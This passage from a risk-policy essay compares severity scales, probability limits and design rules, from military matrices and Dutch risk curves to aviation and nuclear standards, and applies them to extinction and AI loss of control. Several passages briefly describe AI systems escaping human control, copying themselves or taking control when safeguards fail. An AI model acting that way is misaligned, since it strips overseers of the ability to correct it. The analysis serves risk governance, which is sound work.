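A better test is to compare the ratings with expected deaths. Multiplying the lowest death toll in each column by the lowest probability in each row gives the minimum expected deaths for each cell. The 48 cells form 1,128 pairs, and the cell with more expected deaths gets the lower rating in only six of them. The table is therefore very close to a ranking by expected deaths.

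In four of the six exceptions, the cell with the more severe harm gets the lower rating even though it has more expected deaths. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 500 million people has 5,000 expected deaths and a rating of 7, while a 1 in 10 chance of killing 40,000 has 4,000 expected deaths and a rating of 8.

Level 6 harms lose so few points because high ratings cover wider ranges than low ones. Using the same minimums, a rating of 2 covers a factor of 7 in expected deaths, while a rating of 8 covers a factor of 125. The actual range is wider still because extinction is well above the minimum for its column. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths and gets an 8, the same rating as the 1 in 10 chance of 40,000 deaths. This range compression is far smaller than in the military matrix.

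The highest rating also doesn't distinguish between probabilities. A 1 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance both get a 9, so the rating wouldn't show the benefit of a safety measure that cut the chance from 90 percent to 1 percent. This may be harmless when deciding whether to stop, since anyone responsible for a system with even a 1 percent chance of killing everybody ought to do so.

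The likelihood levels also have a gap near the bottom. The lowest ordinary level ends at 1 in 100 million, and the next one starts below 1 in a trillion. A 1 in a billion chance of extinction, or 8.2 expected deaths, falls between them, so the analyst would have to decide whether to rate it a 6 or a 0.

The final report card still doesn't combine the probabilities of small risks, because it uses the highest rating among the scenarios. Each of the 200 small extinction hazards from the earlier example would get a 6, even though they would get an 8 if somebody assessed them together.

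Unlike the military ratings, these don't determine who must sign for a risk. Wisakanto and colleagues intend their report card to inform decisions alongside other evidence and separate rules about which risks are acceptable, so a 9 stops a project only if someone has decided that it should.

### A million deaths and an existential threat

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that used a severity scale to collect expert opinion. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had 272 experts from 37 countries and covered 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

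For each of the 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming the world carried on as usual and once assuming governments and companies took "pragmatic" measures against AI risks. In the first case, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. The five risks with the highest average severity are listed below.

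| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These numbers are alarming, but their meaning depends on how the rubric defines "catastrophic." MIT FutureTech published the full rubric, which has ten kinds of harm. These four are the most relevant here.

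| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Regional disruption |
| 4: Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Regional to national collapse |
| 5: Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Continental to global collapse |

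If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached.

Extinction is therefore in the same category as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, a million deaths would be level 4, two levels below extinction.

The study cannot show how likely the experts thought extinction was, because the same percentage could describe disasters of very different sizes. For example, the 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities would mean 215,000 expected deaths if the experts had all been thinking of a disaster that kills a million people, almost 1.8 billion if they had all been thinking of extinction, and perhaps close to zero if they had been thinking of a financial crash.

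For the same reason, the figures can't show which risk is most likely to cause extinction. Weapons and cyberattacks score about the same as dangerous AI capabilities, but one group of experts might have pictured a terrible war and the other extinction. A ranking by the chance of extinction could differ considerably from the published one.

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, where participants' estimates for 2030 put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The tournaments' higher threshold probably explains some of the difference. Differences in who took part might also contribute, because specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers.

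They acknowledge that the descriptions at one level "might not be equivalent," and suggest that authoritarian lock-in could be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million listed at the same level. The dollar threshold seems even less equivalent. Setting $100 billion next to one million deaths implies $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the value implied by the military standard.

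The money column also has a gap. In pilot tests, the threshold for catastrophic loss was $10 billion, but some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion without extending the level below, so a $50 billion loss has no level. They warn that small changes to the descriptions could move individual risks above or below the 10 percent mark, so the count of 18 is uncertain.

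The 18 percentages also cannot be combined. Eighteen independent risks at 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the results this way because they never asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. A single disaster could easily count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics at once.

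The average severity scores also obscure differences in the chance of catastrophic harm. The first three risks in the table all have a mean of 3.49, but that chance is about five percentage points lower for competitive dynamics than for dangerous capabilities. Averaging scores from 1 to 5 counts the step from Severe to Catastrophic as equal to the step from Negligible to Minor. For anyone concerned mainly with the worst outcomes, the share in the top category is a better measure than the average.

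The study still shows that the experts expect a substantial chance of very serious harm within five years. They think that chance would stay above 10 percent for five of the risks, even with pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues argue that such a probability would be intolerable under many systems of risk regulation. That seems right if the harm is a million deaths, whether or not extinction is part of it, but it is less obvious for a $100 billion loss.

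The rubric handles permanence better than most of the other scales. It puts an authoritarian takeover at level 4 and authoritarian lock-in at level 5, so permanence can raise the level in this column without any extra deaths. If level 5 had been split into one level for survivable disasters and another for extinction or permanent loss of control, the experts would have had to give only one more number per risk.

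### Loss of control without a death count

Scales for AI risk often have no number for loss of control. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They recommend sorting AI systems into tiers by the likelihood and severity of the harm they might do, and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. But they think the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

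An example risk matrix from Caputo and colleagues shows why the top of the scale matters. In it, a 1 percent chance of "serious harm" might be acceptable, while a 5 percent chance might not be. That could be sensible if serious harm means a costly cyberattack. But if the same category included extinction, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would also count as acceptable. Caputo and colleagues want each category to have numerical limits, so the outcome would depend on where people set the last limit.

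When tiers can't be defined by numbers, one suggestion is to build them from scenarios. Analysts describe a harmful outcome in full and use it as the top tier, then use partial versions of it as the lower tiers.

A tiered scale could work for the thirty-year scenario. The lowest tier might be one ministry that can no longer check its AI system's budget. In the next, a whole government tries to regain control of its decisions and fails. The top tier would be the same failure in every country, with no realistic way to reverse it. None of these descriptions requires a death or a dollar figure, and officials could watch for the lower tiers.

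Scenarios cover only what somebody has imagined. A different route to the same loss might not resemble any of the lower tiers, so officials could miss it until it reached the top. Analysts could also disagree about what counts as "no realistic way to reverse it," though that seems no worse than disagreeing about a probability nobody can measure.

Neither regulators nor companies have settled on a common scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" or "critical," a matrix, or a probability distribution, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. One of the code's examples is a matrix that pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. A developer who used only that matrix could not record the severity of a loss of control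 that caused no financial damage.

AI companies mostly avoid the problem by setting thresholds for what a system can do instead of how much harm it might cause. Caputo and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a category for systems that can copy and adapt themselves without human help. A company can test for that ability without first deciding how many deaths a loss of control would be equivalent to.

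Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability threshold shows that harm is possible but not how likely or severe it would be, which depends partly on who uses the system and what defenses they meet. They also note that companies apply such thresholds differently, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them. A system that can copy itself would cross the same threshold whether it caused a small nuisance or a permanent loss of control.

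## Probability limits that tighten as deaths rise

Regulators of dangerous factories have sometimes replaced severity categories with a curve. For each number of deaths, the curve gives the highest yearly probability the regulator will tolerate, and this limit falls as deaths rise. The curve has no top category, so in principle it can run from one death to the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive.

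TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook from a Dutch university, gives the usual formula:

limit = C ÷ N<sup>a</sup>

The limit applies to accidents that kill N or more people. C is the limit for one death, and a determines how steeply the curve falls. If a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. Expected deaths are then the same along the curve, so engineers call the curve risk-neutral. If a = 2, the larger accident must be a hundred times less likely. People who prefer a = 2 think one explosion with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate accidents with one death each.

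### British and Dutch limits

The British limit goes back to Canvey Island, in the Thames, where people lived close to large industrial installations. After some improvements, ministers judged the risk to residents just tolerable, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, based a general criterion on that judgment. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

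HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and warns that this one may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The document is now in the National Archives, but in June 2025 HSE said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

One point doesn't determine the curve, so someone also has to choose a. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn, used a = 1. It mentioned research that questioned giving large accidents extra weight and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths. It also said HSE's policy was not to force a site to reduce a risk that was purely "societal," meaning a risk of many deaths at once with no unusually high risk to any one person.

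The Dutch chose a = 2 and set C at 1 in 1,000 a year. The government first developed this limit for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazard sites, according to *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* by Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues. For 50 deaths, the limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British one.

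TU Delft shows how the square in the Dutch formula can follow from a national limit. Suppose the country has 1,000 sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The yearly national death toll then has a standard deviation of about n × √(1,000p), which for rare accidents is much larger than the average. If three standard deviations must not exceed three deaths a year, then p can be at most 0.001 ÷ n², which is the Dutch line.

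The line was never a hard legal norm. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from a Dutch platform of safety specialists, calls it an orienting value and reports that the curve did not match how officials and citizens experienced risk. The rules changed on January 1, 2024, according to Post's *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid* (2023). Authorities now map the zones around a site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. They must still take account of the chance that ten or more people die, as *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains, but the law no longer prescribes the curve.

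Dutch policy was also inconsistent about a. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the factory criteria gave disproportionate weight to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences counted deaths linearly. One might have expected the opposite, since a flood could kill far more people than an accident at a filling station.

### Extending the curves to 8.2 billion deaths

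The British point gives C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 if a = 1, and C = 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5 if a = 2. The probability limit for extinction is C divided by the world's population in the first case and by its square in the second.

| Deaths | British point, a = 1 | British point, a = 2 | Dutch line, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
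| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 8.2 billion | About 1 in a trillion | About 7 in 10<sup>21</sup> | About 1.5 in 10<sup>23</sup> |

The regulators did not intend their limits to apply to extinction. Extinction would kill 164 million times as many people as the British criterion's 50, and a rule that ministers found reasonable for one industrial site might not be reasonable at that scale. The choice of a also changes the British limit by a factor of 20 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 164 million at extinction.

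The curve still ranks the earlier hazards correctly. If each system lasts 30 years, the worn hoist has a yearly probability of about 1 in 6,000 of killing one person, well within the a = 1 limit of 1 in 100. The extinction hazard has a yearly probability of about 1 in 60 million, roughly 14,000 times its limit. The program manager could have accepted the extinction hazard under the military matrix.

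A limit on each person's risk would not achieve this. HSE's limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If a technology each year had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, nobody's risk would exceed that limit, but the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year.

The curve counts only deaths, so it barely reflects Parfit's distinction between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. The limits for the two wars differ by about 1 percent if a = 1 and 2 percent if a = 2. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as deaths would make the curve reflect the loss of future generations, and would lower the a = 1 limit to 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. The curve sets no limit on permanent disempowerment without deaths, because N is zero.

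### Comparison with natural extinction

We can judge these limits by comparing them with the natural extinction risk that humanity has always faced. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high that risk could be, using only how long humans have already survived. If the yearly extinction rate is constant at μ, the chance of surviving t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. A yearly rate of 1 in 14,000 would have given *Homo sapiens* roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.

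A less demanding test, which rules out only rates that would have made survival less than 10 percent likely, puts the rate below 1 in 87,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the bound is 1 in 870,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether these figures were too low because only survivors can calculate them. This bias made little difference in their more plausible models.

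The a = 1 limit for extinction is almost a million times below even the 1 in 870,000 bound, and the a = 2 limit is about 150 trillion times below it. That doesn't make them absurd. They apply to the risk that one activity adds, and regulators commonly want added risks to be far below the background. HSE, for example, calls a one in a million yearly risk of death extremely small compared with an average background risk of about 1 in 100 a year. The same ratio applied to the 1 in 870,000 bound would give an extinction limit of 1 in 8.7 billion a year, about 90 times looser than the a = 1 curve. (The natural rate could be well below the bound, in which case this limit should be lower too.)

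But nobody could show from experience that an activity met the a = 1 limit, because under the 10 percent test people would have to survive it for 1.9 trillion years, more than 100 times the age of the universe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also stress that their bounds provide no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. Evidence that a new technology met the limit would have to come from a theoretical argument.

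### Compton's three in a million

The best-known probability limit for a global harm comes from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly told her that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

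The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any calculation produced that figure. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) explains that the project's technical report argued from well-established physics that such a chain reaction was unreasonable to expect. The report gave no probability and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large."

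Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected an account that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. If he did say it, the number is weak evidence of the actual risk, but it shows what risk one senior scientist considered acceptable during a world war.

Under the example figures in MIL-STD-882E, a probability of three in a million is Remote. The atmospheric fire would therefore be coded 1D, a Serious risk, and an official at program executive officer level could accept it if the users' representative agreed. With today's population, that official would be accepting about 24,600 expected deaths. If the estimate were just under one in a million, the program manager could accept the risk.

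### Colliders and Mars samples

In 1999 physicists had to address a similar worry that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a "strangelet," a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert the nuclei around it until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups reviewed the danger. One reasoned from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have been hitting for 4.5 billion years, and the other from the rate at which astronomers see stars explode.

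The group that studied stars put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million, and said it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow, because that limit per decade is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth over 500 million years. The Moon group's first paper described an even weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error," a claim the group withdrew after Kent criticized it.

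With a world population of six billion, the star group's main bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious of the Moon group's revised bounds allows up to 60,000. These figures are upper limits, so the real risk could easily be zero. The reviewers also had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets can't exist. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the safety report's conclusion that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. Kent objected that people had presented the bounds as reassuring on their own, without first deciding what risk would be acceptable.

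His own proposed limit is about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. He argues that a limit would have to be at least this strict to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, even if future generations counted for nothing. His limit is about 1,200 times stricter than the British curve with a = 1 and far looser than the same curve with a = 2. He wants societies to agree on limits well before an experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it.

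For samples returned from Mars, a European Science Foundation panel recommended in 2012 that the chance of releasing even one unsterilized particle of a specified minimum size should be below one in a million. This limit applies to a leak rather than a catastrophe, and most leaks would presumably do no harm. Engineers might be able to show that they meet it by testing seals and containers, but they have no comparable way to test whether Martian life could wipe out humanity.

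### Errors in the calculation

Limits on the catastrophe itself run into a problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

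Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The risk of a catastrophe is at least the chance that the argument for its being unlikely is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if that argument is flawed. People sometimes shorten this to the claim that a risk can't be lower than the chance that someone has miscalculated it, which is too strong because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

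A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as top journals. Physicists working on dangerous experiments also make mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

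The Brookhaven review had a flaw too. The paper behind the 2 in 100 million figure relied on about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that at least one was wrong. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and calculated a new upper bound of one in a trillion a year.

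That bound just meets the extrapolated British limit with a = 1. But if the argument for it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the limit is met only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below about 1 in a billion. With a = 2, that chance would have to be below about 7 in 10<sup>18</sup>. No one can measure a probability that small, and it's hard to imagine what evidence would support it.

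The same difficulty affects experts' very small probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. That figure would satisfy every limit in the table with at least 17 orders of magnitude to spare, but it describes the risk only if the physics behind it is right.

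Independent arguments support a safety claim better than extra decimal places in a probability estimate. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability, but it made three arguments. Black holes made by the collider should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that got trapped in the Earth without harming it. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

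If each of the three layers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. Meeting the a = 1 limit would then require the chance of disaster, if all three failed, to be below about 1 in 800, which seems defensible. The a = 2 limit still could not be met. But full independence is doubtful, because one mistaken theory could undermine several layers at once.

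Ord and colleagues did not consider the collider's safety report conclusive. They considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, far looser than the British curve's 0.01 a year. To meet that limit, even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the report, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought that figure needed its own argument.

One could object that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that a pencil has no plausible way to do so, which makes *not* dropping it seem equally likely to cause the disaster. This reply works for pencils, but less well for a new kind of machine when someone has proposed a mechanism for disaster, however speculative.

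Risk estimates for ordinary industrial sites are also uncertain. Jonkman and colleagues report that the calculated risk contours around Dutch factories could shift by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineer's judgment. The government responded by prescribing a single model. This made permits more consistent, but if the model is wrong, the estimates for every site now share the same error.

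### Numerical limits for AI

In December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, and compared this to the requirements for nuclear reactors. Unlike a curve based on deaths, this limit could cover permanent disempowerment, because it applies to loss of control.

If loss of control meant extinction, Russell's limit of one in a hundred million would allow 82 expected deaths a year, about 8,000 times more than the British curve allows with a = 1. Under the military standard's example figures, a risk at Russell's limit would be Improbable, so a program manager could accept it.

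American nuclear operators must show that each reactor has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of core damage and less than a 1 in a million chance of a large radioactive release, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. They found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, and that companies must show they meet it. In AI, they found mostly self-governance and voluntary commitments.

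*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, applies Compton's limit to AI. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which contributors speak only for themselves. It uses a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Even 5 percent is about 17,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million.

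The engineer guessed that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Together, these measures would lower a 5 percent risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, still well above Compton's limit. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safety measures.

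The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the essay admits. The survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period, not one project in one year, and it leaves out the benefits of AI. Compton's number may also have been invented on the spot. But the survey answers could be a thousand times too high and still exceed the limit.

This also weakens the common objection that, if we act on small chances of enormous harm, a large enough imagined disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny," and that risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice.

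A strict limit would be harder to meet for AI than for the colliders. If a collider's safety report is wrong, a catastrophe is still very unlikely, because several other strange physical effects would also have to occur. With an AI system that could take control if its safeguards failed, a mistake in the safety argument might be far more dangerous. Suppose a flawed argument meant a 5 percent chance of losing control in a given year. To meet Russell's limit, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 5 million, thousands of times lower than the estimated rate of retractions in science.

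## Safety rules in which severity overrides probability

Nobody can show from experience that a new technology meets a probability limit like one in a trillion per year. Some safety rules avoid this problem by not requiring a probability estimate when the possible harm is severe enough. Here, "severity-dominant rule", which is not an established term, means any rule that treats sufficiently severe outcomes the same way whatever their estimated probability.

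Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that could poison a nearby city, and its engineers put the chance of that happening at one in ten million a year. A rule for the tank that lets severity override probability could take four forms.

| Form | What it requires | Effect on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rating | Nobody may rate the risk below a set level | The chief executive has to sign for it, however unlikely the accident is |
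| Design rule | The design must have a certain feature | The tank needs a second wall |
| Acceptance ban | Nobody has the authority to accept the risk | The plant can't run while the tank is in its hazard log |
| Permission rule | Work starts only once the hazard is gone | The owner must first show that nothing on the site could poison the city |

The acceptance ban and the permission rule differ in who has to prove what, though they can look identical. Under a ban, the plant stops if somebody identifies the tank as a hazard, so it keeps running if nobody thinks of the tank. The permission rule instead requires the owner to show that no such hazard exists before the plant can start.

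In practice, people who write rules like these tend to let probability back in, usually through a definition or an exception.

### Single failures on aircraft

The best-known design rule of this kind, in the US regulations for large passenger aircraft (14 CFR 25.1309), is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how to comply, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), tells designers to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability."

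Suppose an aircraft would crash if one particular valve jammed, and the manufacturer calculates that this happens once in ten billion flight hours. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable," which means about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and the valve is ten times better than that. The design still breaks the rules because the failure of a single part must not be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

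The manufacturer could add a second valve that does the same job. If each valve jams once in 10,000 hours, both will jam in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. The design then passes the single-failure rule but misses the numerical limit by a factor of ten, so the manufacturer needs better valves or a third one. If the manufacturer can't show that the valves fail independently, for example because they share a hydraulic line, the FAA treats their joint failure as a single failure.

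The ban on single failures predates the use of failure probabilities. Early aircraft had to meet a "single fault" criterion or a similar fail-safe principle. The FAA only began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982, when designs had become much more complex, and it still describes these probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgment.

The rule doesn't cover everything that can bring down an aircraft. It excludes the wings and the rest of the main structure because an aircraft can't carry backups for them. It also excludes burst engine rotors, debris from broken propellers and some jammed flight controls, which other regulations cover.

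Probability still matters for the parts that the rule does cover. The FAA can accept a single failure that would be catastrophic only in extremely remote conditions, or one so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. Manufacturers may also disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that it wouldn't occur, but they can't use probabilistic methods to make that judgment.

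Evacuation equipment is an exception for a different reason. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out the probability of each scenario, so the FAA exempts some escape equipment and emergency lighting from the general rule and instead requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations. This is a useful precedent for dealing with extinction when its probability can't be worked out.

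Regulators don't apply the ban on single failures to every aircraft. The equivalent rule for small airplanes, *Equipment, systems, and installations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable but does not separately ban single failures. The rule for wiring on large aircraft has both requirements.

Until recently, the rules for large aircraft also had a gap. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2024) that its regulations didn't prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with one other to cause a catastrophe. Such an aircraft complied because a crash required two failures, but once the hidden one had occurred, a single further failure could cause a crash. The 2024 rule added requirements for hidden failures, and manufacturers must now list the necessary maintenance tasks in the aircraft's airworthiness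 limitations.

Aviation's top category has no upper bound either. It starts at two deaths, so the same probability limit applies to two deaths and to extinction. The earlier extinction hazard, with a probability of 5 in 10 million over a system's life, would meet that limit, and only the ban on single failures might rule it out. Spread over 30 years of continuous operation, its probability is about 2 in a trillion per hour, roughly 500 times below the limit.

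### Design rules in military programs

MIL-STD-882E has a much weaker design rule, which advises against relying only on training and protective gear for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. The wording is "should be avoided," so a program can ignore the advice without breaking a requirement. A program can also satisfy it by adding one warning device. The matrix then applies as usual, and probability helps determine who signs off on the risk.

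The Department of Defense goes further with software by leaving likelihood out when it sets the required checks, because it considers the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best" to determine. If the possible mishap is Catastrophic and the software acts on its own, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth, even if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. If the software only gives an operator information and no one has to act on it to avoid a mishap, the program can skip the analysis of design and code.

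There is also a minimum rating. If a program omits any of the checks required at the strictest level, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, even if the software seems very unlikely to fail. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the High risk. If the program does all the checks, any remaining problems go through the ordinary risk process.

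An AI system that could cause extinction would get the strictest checks if it controlled dangerous equipment. But analyzing its code might reveal little, because a neural network's behavior depends mostly on numbers it learned in training.

Some space programs have had a rule closer to the aviation one. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019), an approved Air Force version of the standard, includes an optional task for launch safety. Under this task, any single component failure, human error or design feature that could cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap is unacceptable. For safety-critical command and control, any two independent failures that could together cause such a mishap are also unacceptable. The contract can also name categories of hazard as unacceptable.

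"Unacceptable" leaves room for negotiation, because the program manager can modify the task and the contractor only has to reduce the risk to "an acceptable level as negotiated" between them. The idea isn't new to the department. The Space and Missile Systems Center took the task from an industry standard, which had adapted it from an appendix to the 1993 military edition.

### Nuclear accidents that designers must "practically eliminate"

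Nuclear safety has something close to a permission rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear power plants, SSR-2/1 (revised in 2016), call for designers to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that would lead to an early or a large radioactive release. A release is early if people outside the plant would need protection but probably wouldn't get it in time. It is large if protective measures limited in area and duration wouldn't be enough.

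Designers can meet this requirement by making the sequence physically impossible or by showing "with a high level of confidence" that it is extremely unlikely. For example, filling the building around a reactor with nitrogen leaves too little oxygen for hydrogen to explode there. But someone also has to show that the nitrogen will be there when needed, which is again a question of probability.

The agency's guidance warns designers not to claim practical elimination just because a calculated probability is below some cut-off. The rule is therefore stricter than a probability limit, but looser than the Eliminated level in MIL-STD-882E, which applies only to mishaps that cannot happen.

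It would be hard to say with a "high level of confidence" that the extinction hazard is extremely unlikely. A probability of 5 in 10 million may be small enough to qualify, but an estimate with no data behind it can't support much confidence.

### Proposals for AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that the law implies a "severity-first" approach. Under this approach, a regulator first assesses how severe the harm could be, and estimates its probability only if the severity is above a threshold.

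Their clearest example is the ban on police use of real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places. They think the ban depends only on how severely these systems affect people's rights. If lawmakers had multiplied severity by probability, a very severe but very unlikely harm could have ended up in the lowest class.

But probability can still change the result after severity has been considered, so putting severity first doesn't make it dominant. Companies can take a system off the law's high-risk list if they judge that it poses no significant risk. One of the bans covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to. Purpose matters too, since employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. These rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and Gasiola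 and colleagues don't apply their argument to extinction.

Rogero, the former ExxonMobil engineer whose MIRI essay compares AI with Compton's limit, builds a case for halting AI development from the risk matrices used in oil refineries. The highest yearly risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from one source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. For accidents that could kill hundreds or thousands, assessors use an extended matrix and expect several redundant layers of protection. If they can't guarantee safety at the required level of confidence, the operation is "not begun in the first place."

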